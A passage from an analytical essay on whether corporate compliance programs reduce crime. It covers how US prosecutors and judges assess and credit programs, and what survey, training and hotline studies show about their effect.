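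## How prosecutors and judges assess programs, and how often they give credit

Prosecutors give most of the credit, so the dispute between Krawiec and Arlen and Kraakman depends heavily on how well prosecutors can tell a working program from a cosmetic one. In 2017 the Justice Department's Criminal Division first published the questions it wants its prosecutors to ask. The latest version, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), has more than twenty pages under three headings:

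1. Is the program well designed?
2. Does it have the resources and authority to function?
3. Does it work in practice?

Prosecutors' answers to the Justice Department's questions about a compliance program affect whether the company faces charges, how large a fine it pays and what it must promise to do. The department calls the questions "neither a checklist nor a formula" and sets no passing score, because companies' risks differ so much.

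The invented device makers show the kind of failure that falls under each heading. Birch's program was badly designed because it lectured staff while the bribe money moved through distributors. Alder's compliance manager lacked resources and authority because she had no audit budget and was ordered to leave the ten largest accounts alone. Neither program worked in practice, but that is hard to establish when most of the bribes never came to light.

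### Is the program well designed?

Prosecutors start by learning how the company makes its money. They then ask whether it designed its program to address the crimes most likely in that business. A company that focused on its riskiest transactions may get credit even if it failed to prevent a violation.

At Birch, prosecutors would ask why the company needed distributors, whether the contracts described their services, whether the distributors did the work, and whether their pay was normal for the industry and region. They would also ask whether Birch had the right to inspect the distributors' books and had ever used it. An inspection leaves working papers and a list of questioned payments, which would show that the right was more than a line in a contract.

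Prosecutors ask whether people in risky jobs got more specific training than the general course, whether the course covered earlier incidents, and what happened to employees who failed the test. They also ask whether the company has evaluated the training's effect on employees' behavior. Attendance records show only who took the course, but comparing distributor payments before and after it would give some evidence of its effect, especially if some regions took it later than others.

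Prosecutors also learn little from the mere existence of a hotline, so they ask whether employees know about it and feel comfortable using it, and whether the company has tested it by following a report from start to finish. A company that has run such a test can show who received the report, when, and what they did about it.

### Does it have resources and authority?

Under this heading, the department tells prosecutors to look for a "paper program." Many of the questions are about whether something happened. The table puts some of them in plain words and lists records where the answers might be found, though the department does not prescribe these records.

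| What prosecutors ask | Records that might answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Has the company stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected? | The written objection, the final contract, and the name of anyone who overruled the objection |
| Has management refused requests for staff or money, and why? | Budget requests beside the approved budgets |
| Can compliance staff get the data they need in reasonable time? | Dates of data requests and replies |
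| Does the company have much better technology for finding sales than for finding risks? | Software and staffing budgets for both |
| Do compliance staff meet the board without senior managers in the room? | Attendance lists |
| Has the company treated similar misconduct differently? | Every disciplinary case for the same offense, sorted by rank and sales |
| Has misconduct cost anyone pay? | Bonuses the company withheld or took back, as a share of those it awarded |
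| Can staff meet their sales targets legally? | Targets beside results in branches with clean audits |

Questions about past events are harder to answer falsely than questions about policy. A company can quickly write a rule for taking back bonuses, but it can give prosecutors a real example only if it has taken one back.

A single example of a cancelled sale still proves little. Alder could cancel one small sale a year and keep the file for prosecutors. Cedar, which audits its distributors, might have few cancelled sales to show because its staff have stopped proposing suspicious ones. Prosecutors would need to know how often the compliance manager objected to a sale and how often it went ahead anyway. They would also have to notice that Alder's compliance manager never saw the largest accounts.

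The question about sales targets is relevant to Laufer's "winking" executives, who encourage crime without leaving a record, because a sales director who expects bribes may never put that in writing but still writes down the targets.

### Does it work in practice?

Prosecutors consider how the misconduct was discovered. If the program found it, the department tells them to treat that as a strong sign that the program was working. If someone else did, they ask which audits should have found it, whether those audits took place, and whether the company missed earlier warnings such as a complaint.

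Detecting misconduct is better evidence that a program works than having a policy, but it doesn't show how much misconduct the program missed. A company that catches its only bribery scheme and a company that catches one of ten can both show prosecutors one success.

Prosecutors also ask for a root-cause analysis, an inquiry into the conditions that allowed the misconduct. Suppose a salesperson pays a bribe out of an inflated commission. The analysis would examine who approved the commission, why the auditors skipped his region, and whether his manager's bonus depended on the account. Prosecutors then check whether the company changed its controls and whether anyone higher up faced consequences, including managers who failed to supervise. They also ask whether the company has ever disciplined anyone for this type of misconduct. A company that fires the salesperson and changes nothing else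 has blamed the crime on one disobedient employee, as Laufer predicted companies would.

Missing messages can make all of this impossible to reconstruct. Prosecutors therefore ask which messaging apps employees use for business, whether the messages disappear, and whether the company has punished anyone for refusing to hand them over.

The department admits that judging a program as it stood at the time of the offense is one of the hardest parts of the job, particularly when the misconduct went unnoticed at first. Prosecutors ask how the company measures its program's success, but the guidance gives them no standard for a good answer. Their most exact question is how the company measures the precision and recall of software that searches for suspicious transactions. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are improper, and recall is the share of improper transactions that the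 software flags. If an auditor plants 20 fake invoices and the software flags 12, its recall on the planted invoices is 60%. Its recall on real bribes could be lower, since the people paying them may hide them better.

### How the questions changed

The 2017 list grouped its questions by topic. In April 2019 the department reorganized them under the three headings. In June 2020 it added resources and authority to the wording of the second heading and asked about access to data. In March 2023 it put more emphasis on bonuses and on employees' personal phones and messaging apps. In September 2024 it added questions about artificial intelligence and whistleblower protection. Global Relay's *The DOJ revises Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs to spotlight new tech* describes the changes as mainly about new technology and data analytics.

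In 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice made some of its wording less pointed. It had asked what "information or metrics" a company used to detect the type of misconduct under investigation, and it dropped the word "metrics." It also dropped a question about whether the company spent a disproportionate amount of time policing low-risk areas. It now asks whether the company gives greater scrutiny to greater risks, which a company can more easily answer with a yes.

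The 2024 version appears to be current. In *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, Galeotti (2025), the head of the Criminal Division, cited it as the standard for judging programs, and the department does not seem to have revised it since.

### The criticism by Chen and Soltes

Hui Chen advised the department's prosecutors on compliance from 2015 to 2017. In 2018 she and Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, published *Why Compliance Programs Fail* in Harvard Business Review. They argued that companies rely on activity measures that do not show whether a program works. A 95% completion rate for training tells a company who finished the course, but not whether those people understood it or would refuse to pay a bribe. An employee's signature on the code of conduct helps the company discipline that employee later, which is mainly a legal benefit.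 Survey and hotline figures include only the people who chose to respond or call. (Soltes later tested hotlines by contacting them himself.)

They also criticize the officials who judge programs. Prosecutors are experts in proving crimes, but few have run a compliance department or designed a way to measure one. Much of their information about a program comes from the company's lawyers, who choose what to present. Prosecutors can easily count policies and training hours, but they have little basis for estimating how many bribes a program prevented.

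The department has partly addressed this. Chen worked on the 2017 questions, and later versions include more questions about data. In 2022 the department's Fraud Section hired Matt Galvin, who had built a data-based compliance system at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev. But a few specialists can't examine every program closely. The department has also never said how much misconduct an effective program should prevent or catch, so two prosecutors could follow the guidance and reach opposite conclusions about Birch.

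U.S. Department of Justice officials also defend publishing the questions, arguing that companies that know what prosecutors expect are more likely to build programs that detect and prevent misconduct. If Krawiec is right, those companies may just prepare better answers. Companies do study the list. The Volkov Law Group's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* describes the guidance as having "talismanic significance."

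How much preparation helps a cosmetic program probably depends on what prosecutors ask. A company can buy a code of conduct, but to show that someone lost a bonus, it has to take one away. That penalty may discourage misconduct even if the company imposed it only to impress prosecutors.

### Self-disclosure and the 2026 policy

On March 10, 2026, the department adopted its first corporate enforcement policy covering all its criminal cases except antitrust. According to Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026), the policy replaced separate policies that individual offices had adopted since 2022. One of these, from federal prosecutors in Manhattan, was only weeks old. In August, White & Case (2026) still described the March policy as the most recent version.

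Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* sets out how prosecutors treat companies under it:

- **Declination.** Prosecutors will not charge a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time, if there are no aggravating circumstances.
- **Near miss.** If a company falls short only because its good-faith report came too late to count as voluntary, for example, or because of aggravating circumstances, prosecutors will normally offer a non-prosecution agreement. It lasts less than three years, includes no monitor, and cuts the fine to between 50% and 75% below the bottom of the guideline range.
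- **Everyone else.** Prosecutors decide case by case.

In deciding on a declination, prosecutors count a compliance program as part of fixing the problem, along with a root-cause analysis, discipline and the preservation of business records. An existing program is not a separate condition, so a company that had none when the crime happened can build one afterward and still qualify. If a company's program discovers a crime and the company fixes the problem but does not report the crime, it cannot count on a declination.

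According to the Compliance Podcast Network's *Extensive Remediation*, internal reports at the grain company Scoular in 2019 alleged improper practices connected with inspection fees in Mexico. Scoular changed how it shipped grain and stopped dealing directly with the customs brokers involved. It still got no credit for self-disclosure, because it had not told the Fraud Section voluntarily and in time, and it entered into a deferred prosecution agreement.

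The Criminal Division's January 2023 policy gave compliance programs a more prominent role. Latham & Watkins' *DOJ’s Updated Corporate Enforcement Policy Aims to Incentivize Compliance* lists an effective program, immediate self-disclosure, and extraordinary cooperation as the three requirements for a declination when there were aggravating circumstances.

Prosecutors now have a clearer way to reward companies for detecting misconduct than for preventing it. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* argues that the Justice Department's policy makes a strong program more important, because a company must find misconduct before it can report it. A company that learns of misconduct from an internal whistleblower may still get credit after the whistleblower has gone to the department, but it has to report as soon as it reasonably can, and within 120 days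 at most. It could lose its declination if it leaves a hotline report unread for four months.

Credit for disclosure also has an advantage over credit for having a program, because a company whose program detects nothing has nothing to report. The difference shows in Arlen and Kraakman's example, where monitoring cut violations from five to three but raised the chance of detecting each one from 1/5 to 1/2, and the fine for each violation was *F*. Suppose the authorities would still find a fifth of those three violations on their own, and the company finds the additional cases first, reports them and pays no fine for them.

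- A company with real monitoring then has expected fines of 3 × 1/5 × *F* = 0.6*F*.
- A company with a cosmetic program still has five violations and reports none, so its expected fines are 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*.

If any program that looks good earns a 60% discount, expected fines are 0.4*F* with the cosmetic program and 0.6*F* with the real one. Credit for disclosure makes expected fines lower with the real program, and it doesn't require anyone to judge the program's design.

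The calculation assumes that companies report what they find. Disclosure can lead to investigations, lawsuits and the loss of illegal profits, so a company that thinks the authorities will never find out may prefer silence. It may also doubt that it will get the promised credit. In *What Enforcement Record Says About Timely Disclosure*, Gaskin reviewed nearly two dozen enforcement actions from the past decade and concluded that credit may be less certain than the department advertises. Some of those actions predate the department's current promises, so they are an imperfect guide to how prosecutors will apply those promises.

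An existing program can still make a large difference to a near miss, because the discount applies to the fine calculated under the sentencing guidelines. For example, a company with a base fine of $10 million might report promptly but after the authorities already know, cooperate fully, accept responsibility, and have no other adjustments.

| Company | Culpability score | Bottom of fine range | Fine after 50–75% reduction |
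| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No program at the time | 3 | $6 million | $1.5–3 million |
| Effective program at the time | 0 | $0.5 million | $125,000–250,000 |

The program reduces the fine by a factor of twelve, if prosecutors accept that it was effective.

### Fewer monitors

A monitor can learn more about a program than a prosecutor can from a company's presentation, because the monitor works with the company for months or years and can compare what it promised with what its staff do. But monitors are expensive, and companies complain that some stray beyond the original problem.

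The Criminal Division narrowed its use of monitors in May 2025. Galeotti (2025), in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, told prosecutors to impose a monitor only if they could not expect the company to build an effective program or prevent a repeat of the crime without one. The division reviewed whether each existing monitorship was still necessary. It had also ended several settlements early. New agreements with companies that cooperate and fix their problems can last longer than three years only in very rare cases.

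In his separate memorandum on monitors, Galeotti listed four things for prosecutors to weigh:

- the risk that the company will commit another serious crime affecting US interests
- whether another regulator can supervise it
- how good its program and culture are at the time of the settlement
- whether it has tested its program and can keep testing it

The memorandum also requires a cap on monitors' hourly rates, advance approval of their costs, and meetings among the company, the monitor and prosecutors at least twice a year.

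Covington's *DOJ's Criminal Division Sweetens the Pot for Companies* (2023) says that in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to seek monitors for companies that reported themselves and had an effective program by the time of the settlement.

The instruction on testing is closer to an outcome measure than most of the department's questions. Prosecutors must consider whether the company has shown that its controls would probably detect and prevent similar misconduct, and whether new controls have been in place long enough to show that they work. But the company runs the tests or hires the people who do. At the end of the agreement, its executives must also certify under penalty of law that the program is effective, which gives them a reason to check, though an executive can honestly certify a program that does not work. Boeing's 2021 settlement had no monitor, and three years later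 prosecutors concluded that the company had broken its promises about its compliance program.

Monitors are not fully independent either. The company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and can ask for others, and the company must promise not to employ the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. But monitors who want more of this work need future companies to nominate them, so a reputation for being difficult could lose them jobs.

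### The British approach

British law lets some companies avoid conviction if they had a good enough compliance program. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offense when someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, but it has a complete defense if it can prove it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. A newer offense of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, applies to large organizations and allows a defense of "reasonable procedures." A cosmetic program that passes as real could therefore help a company more in a British court than under the US guidelines, where an effective program only lowers the fine. But the company has to convince a jury. In 2018 a jury rejected the defense of Skansen Interiors, a contractor with about 30 employees, even though it had reported the bribery itself. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major cases,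 updated its guidance on evaluating compliance programs in November 2025. Like the US guidance, it focuses on whether a program works in practice and offers no fixed test. Prosecutors use it to assess these defenses and to decide on charges and deferred prosecution agreements.

### What happens at sentencing

The U.S. Sentencing Commission counts how often judges give credit for compliance programs. The table combines the thirty-year figures that Grilli and colleagues published with fiscal 2025 figures from the Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*. Except for the total of 110, the fiscal 2025 figures cover only the 36 organizations for which the Commission recorded the fine calculation.

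| | Fiscal 1992–2021 | Fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organizations sentenced | 4,946 | 110 |
| Fine reduced for an effective program | 11 | 1 |
| No program | 89.6% | 35 of 36 |
| Score raised because managers took part in the crime or tolerated it | 58.3% of those sentenced under the fine guidelines | 24 of 36 |
| Five-point reduction for self-reporting | 1.5% | None |

Judges have been far more willing to order compliance programs than to give credit for them. Since fiscal 2000, they have ordered about one in five convicted organizations to adopt an effective program.

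About 70% of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees. The median fine was $100,000, although a few huge penalties pulled the average above $9 million. In a company with 20 employees, the person who committed the crime may well be the owner, whose involvement counts heavily against the reduction. Managers were involved at a large number of the companies, which explains some of the missing reductions even if judges are not hostile to compliance programs.

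Another weakness of the fiscal 2025 table is that it has no row for organizations whose program the judge considered ineffective. It has only one row for those with an effective program and one for those with no program. Some of the 35 organizations in the "no program" row may therefore have had an ineffective program, and they could include companies like Alder and Birch.

Watnik (2023), in *DOJ and Sentencing Commission Guidelines*, writes that 58% of the 90 organizations sentenced in 2021 had a compliance program, compared with 10.4% over the thirty years. She takes this as a sign that companies increasingly value compliance. The 58% figure is doubtful because the Commission's key findings give almost the same percentage, 58.3%, for organizations whose score rose because of managers' involvement, and she may have confused the two.

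Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that programs have improved. As more companies adopt programs, more of the companies that commit crimes will have them, whether or not the programs work. The share would also rise if prosecutors became less willing to spare companies that had programs.

### Companies missing from the sentencing figures

Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking an effective program may contribute to criminal prosecutions. The sentencing data include only companies that were caught, charged and convicted, and a program can affect each of those steps, so the 89.6% figure doesn't show that programs prevent crime.

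Suppose the authorities discover crimes at 1,000 companies, half of which have compliance programs that have no effect on crime. Suppose also that prosecutors give credit for the programs anyway, so only 4% of the companies with programs are convicted, compared with 36% of those without.

| | Companies caught | Convicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a program | 500 | 20 |
| Without a program | 500 | 180 |

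In this example, 90 percent of the convicted companies have no program, almost exactly the Commission's figure, even though the programs prevented nothing. Programs that prevent crimes could produce the same figure, and so could a mix of effective and ineffective programs. The sentencing data are not enough to determine which of these explanations is correct.

Company size creates a similar problem. If nine in ten small companies have no formal program, a group of mostly small convicted companies will have few programs even if prosecutors give programs no weight. The Commission reports how many convicted organizations lacked a program, but a fair comparison also needs the share that lacked one among unconvicted companies of the same size and industry.

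Selection also distorts the figures on credit. Companies whose programs impressed prosecutors may have received a declination or a deferred prosecution agreement, so judges never sentenced them. The same is true of many companies that reported themselves, which helps explain why only 1.5% of sentenced organizations got the full reduction for doing so. The 11 reductions show that credit is rare at sentencing but do not measure how often prosecutors give it earlier.

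Prosecutors' decisions are harder to count because many investigations end without an announcement, though some declinations are public, including the one Morgan Stanley received in 2012. The 2026 policy requires prosecutors to explain in a settlement why the company received a particular amount of credit for cooperation. If they also published an explanation of how they judged the company's compliance program, for declinations as well as settlements, researchers could check whether the programs that earned credit later caught or prevented more crime.

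## Surveys and statistics: do companies with programs break the law less?

Researchers can look beyond the sentencing records by comparing companies with and without compliance programs, or companies that use their programs heavily with those that barely use them. They have made such comparisons since at least the 1980s, with conflicting results, partly because two problems, reverse causation and detection, can make a good program look bad or a useless one look good.

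### Reverse causation and the detection problem

Companies often adopt a program because they are already in trouble, so programs that work can look harmful when researchers compare companies that have one with companies that don't. Suppose companies in a risky industry commit four violations a year each, and companies in a safe industry commit one. The risky companies get caught, adopt programs and cut their violations to three. The safe companies don't adopt programs. A researcher who compares the two groups finds three violations a year at each company with a program and one at each company without, even though the programs prevented a quarter of the risky companies' violations.

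Reverse causation can also make a useless program look effective. If the most law-abiding managers adopt programs first, their companies will have fewer violations than others even if the programs do nothing. Researchers can adjust for a company's size and industry, and sometimes for its past record, but not easily for how honest its managers are.

The detection problem arises because researchers can count only the violations that somebody found, and a good program finds more of them. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, monitoring cut violations by 40%, from five to three, but raised the number that the authorities could expect to detect by 50%, from 1 to 1.5, so the company would look worse in the records.

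Few studies address both the detection problem and reverse causation. Researchers can reduce the first by counting violations that outsiders find, such as those that government inspectors record. They can reduce the second by following the same company over time or, better, by studying a change that the companies did not choose.

### Codes, and whether anyone enforces them

By the mid-1990s nearly every large US company had some kind of ethics policy. *Corporate ethics practices in the mid-1990's* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999) surveyed the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, and found that they differed widely in what they did to carry out their policies. Most had taken cheap and possibly symbolic steps, such as adopting a code, and many had done little more.

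In *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance*, published the same year, Weaver and his colleagues looked for the reasons. They distinguished between practices that a company can easily decouple from its daily work, such as a code that employees can ignore, and practices that it has to build into that work, such as performance reviews that count ethical conduct. Outside pressure encouraged mainly the practices that are easy to decouple, while committed top managers encouraged both kinds. Credit for compliance programs is a form of outside pressure, so this result supports Krawiec's worry about what credit encourages. But the researchers measured which practices companies adopted, not how often they broke the law, and a company with a neglected code might still have broken it no more often than its competitors.

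McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers looked at violations directly in *Ethical compliance programs and corporate illegality* (2002), which they presented as a test of the assumptions behind the sentencing guidelines. They compared companies' ethics codes, communication about ethics, training and personnel practices with their records under federal workplace safety law. Companies with more of these measures generally did not have fewer violations. The researchers suggested that some companies might be using their programs as window dressing to deflect blame for illegal acts.

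Safety violations are a reasonable outcome to measure because they are recorded by government inspectors rather than by the company's own program. The count still depends on detection, though. Inspectors also respond to workers' complaints, so a company that encourages employees to speak up may get more inspections. Reverse causation is also possible, because companies with bad safety records have more reason to adopt a program.

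My main doubt about the result concerns its reach.

Ethics programs of that period mostly covered subjects like bribery, conflicts of interest and fraud, and training on those subjects doesn't make machines safer. Krawiec read early results of this kind as evidence that programs don't reduce misconduct. The results fit her theory, but they are also consistent with programs reducing bribery and doing nothing for safety.

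Combining many studies gives a more favorable picture. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, found that most research on codes had examined how common they were, what they contained or what people thought of them. Studies of whether codes worked had conflicting results. Her meta-analysis statistically combined those results and estimated the effect of having a code separately from the effects of enforcing it and of top managers supporting it. All three had positive and statistically significant effects on ethical decisions and behavior.

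The word "decisions" is a broad label for that evidence. Schell-Busey distinguished between people's judgments about whether an act is wrong, their intentions, and what they do. A salesperson may judge a bribe to be wrong, intend to refuse, and pay it anyway at the end of a bad quarter. Her pooled results on enforcement among individual employees concerned judgments and intentions. She drew on studies that asked people whether their company enforced its code to assess the behavior of whole companies. This is decent evidence that enforcement matters to employees, but weaker evidence about how many crimes it prevents.

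Schell-Busey's results and the workplace safety study can both be right. Employees who know that their company enforces its code may give better answers about ethical dilemmas even while its accident-prone factories keep breaking safety rules.

### Promises to self-regulate

Before 2002, the US chemical industry's Responsible Care program provided a test of what companies do when they promise to behave better but face no outside certification requirement and no penalty for performing badly. The industry's trade association created the program, which set environmental and safety standards for its members, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984.

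Supporters of such programs expected companies to improve because their peers were improving and good practice would come to seem normal. Critics expected some companies to join for the reputation and do little. King and Lenox tested both predictions against members' pollution records in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the study covered 1,500 chemical companies and accounted for each plant's size and products. Members reduced their pollution, but *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that they did so significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

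Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison doesn't prove that membership slowed their progress in cutting pollution. Members may have had pollution that was harder to eliminate, in ways that plant size and product type don't capture. The pollution figures also came from the plants, which report their toxic releases to a federal inventory. If membership led plants to count their releases more carefully each year, their progress would look slower than it was. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that joining was enough to make members cut pollution faster than nonmembers.

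King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more successful programs use pressure from advocacy groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance. He also writes that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for helping to improve Responsible Care.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when companies keep such promises. They studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. These reductions resemble the credit that prosecutors offer, so the results are especially relevant here.

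Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The finding about threats can be reconciled with King and Lenox's call for explicit sanctions because the two studies deal with different moments. A plant that promises to police itself because a regulator is about to punish it may only want the regulator to go away. Plants that volunteer may be more serious, but they still have to keep spending money on the promise for years, and regular inspections give them a reason to.

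Companies under deferred prosecution agreements resemble the plants that were least likely to keep their promises, because they too have broken the law and made their promises under threat. If companies that pay bribes behave like plants that pollute, those promises need close supervision, and the Criminal Division's 2025 decision to use fewer monitors reduces that supervision. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can measure bribes the way an inspector measures smokestack emissions.

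### Training

Laufer, who compared compliance programs to insurance, later helped test one part of them, ethics training. In *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2014) surveyed employees of a bank before and after it introduced a single session of formal ethics training. Two years later, employees still reported observing less unethical behavior and having stronger intentions to behave ethically. The researchers also found lasting improvements in the bank's norms and in employees' view of how well it handled ethics.

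Employees also rated the bank's stated values as more important after the training, but that effect faded by the end of the second year. The other improvements lasted, so the researchers doubted that employees were behaving better because they had absorbed the bank's values. Perhaps the session taught people what their colleagues would tolerate, which can influence how employees behave even if they find the official values unconvincing.

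The detection problem makes one of these results more persuasive. Training should help employees recognize misconduct, so they should report seeing more of it afterward even if nothing has changed. Instead, they reported an improvement. But training also teaches employees which answers the bank wants to hear, and comparing one bank before and after training can't rule out other causes, such as a new manager or a scandal at a competitor. The study is reasonable evidence against the claim that training is always cosmetic, but a study of one bank can't show how often it is.

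Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter had a stronger design, because they used a change that neither the employees nor their employers had chosen. Wealth Professional's *A study from the University of Notre Dame has examined whether ethics training works* describes their data on nearly 1.2 million investment advisers and financial representatives at US broker-dealers over ten years. In 2010, the share of the investment adviser qualification exam covering rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%, with technical questions making up the rest. Advisers who qualified before the change had therefore studied more ethics than those who qualified after it, for a reason unrelated to their honesty.

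Advisers who took the newer exam were more likely to commit misconduct. The difference might have come from ignorance of particular rules, so the researchers also checked 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which anybody should know are wrong, and found the same pattern. The Mendoza College of Business at Notre Dame, where Kowaleski taught, adds that advisers who had passed the exam with more ethics content were more likely to leave a firm during a scandal.

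Ethics Unwrapped's *Can Ethics Be Taught* notes that the effect disappeared among advisers who joined firms where wrongdoing was pervasive. Advisers who already had several years of experience, or who had already broken the rules, responded little or not at all. A company that sends its veteran salespeople to an ethics course after a bribery case is training people much like the advisers who responded least.

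An exam also takes more effort than most company training. Candidates study for weeks because they can't work as advisers unless they pass, while employees can often finish an online course by clicking through the slides.

### Hotlines that employees use

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, took up Laufer's question of whether a busier ethics hotline means more misconduct or more trust. They obtained records of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of hotline systems, and compared the volume of reports with what later happened to each company. Companies with more reports should go on to have more fines and lawsuits if reports mainly reflect misconduct, but fewer if reports mainly reflect a company's ability to hear about problems.

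Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits, meaning lawsuits large enough to matter to investors. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier draft. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than five in six others do.

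| Difference at the company with heavier use | Over the next year | Over the next three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Settlements fell by more than the number of lawsuits, so the remaining lawsuits were probably less serious too. The draft found no sign that companies with busy hotlines had more employees reporting them to regulators. One would expect more of those reports if the companies simply had more to report.

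All of these companies had bought a hotline from the same provider, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required public companies to have one. They would all have scored the same on a checklist, but the companies whose employees used the hotline did better than those whose employees didn't. Some leadership teams nevertheless said their goal was to have no reports, according to NAVEX's *Research whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*. A company can achieve that by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

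The study still can't show that the hotlines caused the difference, because good management could produce both heavier hotline use and fewer lawsuits. In the earlier draft, companies whose managers were better protected from shareholders used their hotlines less. So did companies whose accounts showed more signs of earnings manipulation. Stubben and Welch suggested that active hotlines may discourage manipulation, or that managers who manipulate earnings may not want employees to have a hotline.

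The study is also limited as evidence about corporate crime, because about 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment. About 16% concerned business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress had required the hotlines. A company that learns of a harassment complaint early can often resolve it before the employee sues, but it may never get a call about a bribery scheme if everyone who knows about the scheme benefits from it.

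### Surveys by the compliance industry

Compliance organizations report much larger benefits. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *State of Ethics in Large Companies* covers companies with at least 90,000 employees. At companies with effective programs, 33% of workers had observed misconduct, compared with more than 62% at the others. At the companies with effective programs, 4% of workers experienced retaliation for reporting, and 3% felt pressure to break the rules.

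The Initiative, a group of three nonprofit organizations whose research arm publishes the surveys, has an interest in these results. According to its own *Ethics & Compliance Training* (2017), it provides research, networking and certification to more than 450 member organizations. Those members have reason to welcome evidence that compliance programs work, and the people who run the programs can use it to defend their budgets, though this doesn't make the figures false.

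How the survey measures a program is a bigger concern than who publishes it, because the same employees rate the program and report misconduct. Someone who has just watched her manager falsify an expense claim will probably not call the company's program effective, so misconduct lowers the program's rating even if the program has no influence on misconduct (reverse causation). Nearly all companies of this size have a code, training and a hotline, so the survey is comparing programs employees believe in with programs they don't.

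The Initiative's figures are more useful for illustrating the detection problem. At companies with effective programs, 87% of the employees who saw misconduct reported it, compared with 32% at companies without them. The table applies those rates to 100 employees at each type of company, rounding to whole people.

| Per 100 employees | Effective program | No effective program |
| --- | --- | --- |
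| Saw misconduct | 33 | 62 |
| Saw it and reported it | 29 | 20 |
| Saw it and kept quiet | 4 | 42 |

The company with the effective program has about half as many witnesses to misconduct but nearly 50% more reports, so an executive who judged the two companies by their number of reports would wrongly think it was the worse one.

Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, a guide to research for businesses and teachers, warns that vendors conduct or commission much of the survey research on programs and that the field needs more independent work. It also notes that many companies won public praise for their ethics while committing serious wrongdoing. The guide still concludes from the surveys that programs are at least somewhat successful. It cites a 2012 survey by the Institute of Business Ethics, a British organization, in which European employees whose companies had formal programs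 reported less misconduct and less pressure to behave unethically. A weakness of that survey is that it records employees' perceptions rather than actual misconduct.

National trends don't show whether programs reduce misconduct either, because we can't observe how much there would have been without them. Ethical Systems cites a 2013 survey that found workplace misconduct at a historic low. Stucke argued a year after that survey, in *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs*, that illegal and unethical corporate conduct was still pervasive, although one association of compliance officers had grown from 19 members in 1992 to more than 1,200 in 2012.

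### Which parts go with less misconduct

The academic studies best support the parts of a program that people use or that demand something of someone, such as hotlines that receive many reports, codes that the company enforces, and ethics training with an exam that candidates must pass. Codes alone have a mixed record. Public promises that no outsider checks have a poor record, and companies with bad histories are the least likely to keep them. The measured benefits are also modest. A few percent fewer lawsuits is worthwhile, but far less than the halving of misconduct that the industry survey suggests.

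Frequent hotline use may be only a sign of a well-run company, and not the reason it obeys the law. That distinction matters a great deal to a legislator who hopes to reduce crime by requiring hotlines. It matters less to a prosecutor trying to recognize a cosmetic program, because a busy hotline would still be a clue that management is serious. The clue would lose some of its value, though, once companies learned that it earned credit, since a company can raise the number of calls by encouraging employees to report trivial complaints.

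David Hess, a professor of business law at the University of Michigan, reviewed the research on compliance programs in 2016 and concluded that companies and the government rely too much on the existence of a program. In Guest (2016), *Compliance cannot compel ethical behavior*, he says that companies concentrate on activity measures and neglect the informal pressures that employees put on one another. He proposed adding two requirements to the sentencing guidelines. The first would require a company to monitor its informal system of communication and sanctions and encourage one that supports the program. The second would require it to periodically assess how employees perceive its ethical climate.

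Employees' perceptions are more useful for finding problems than for proving that a program works. If a company uses them as proof, they are open to the same objections as the industry surveys. At Alder, the device maker with the cosmetic program, an anonymous survey might reveal that salespeople know the ten largest accounts are off limits to the compliance manager. At Birch, where management is sincere and the bribes go through distributors, employees might truthfully report an excellent climate, so somebody would still have to audit the distributors.

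## Experiments and field tests: checking a program by using it

An auditor can test whether Birch would notice a bribe paid through a distributor by slipping a fake invoice, for consulting that never happened, in among the distributor's real ones and seeing who, if anyone, questions it. The test shows whether staff apply Birch's invoice policy when they are busy. Birch's documents would show only that the policy exists and that staff have signed it.

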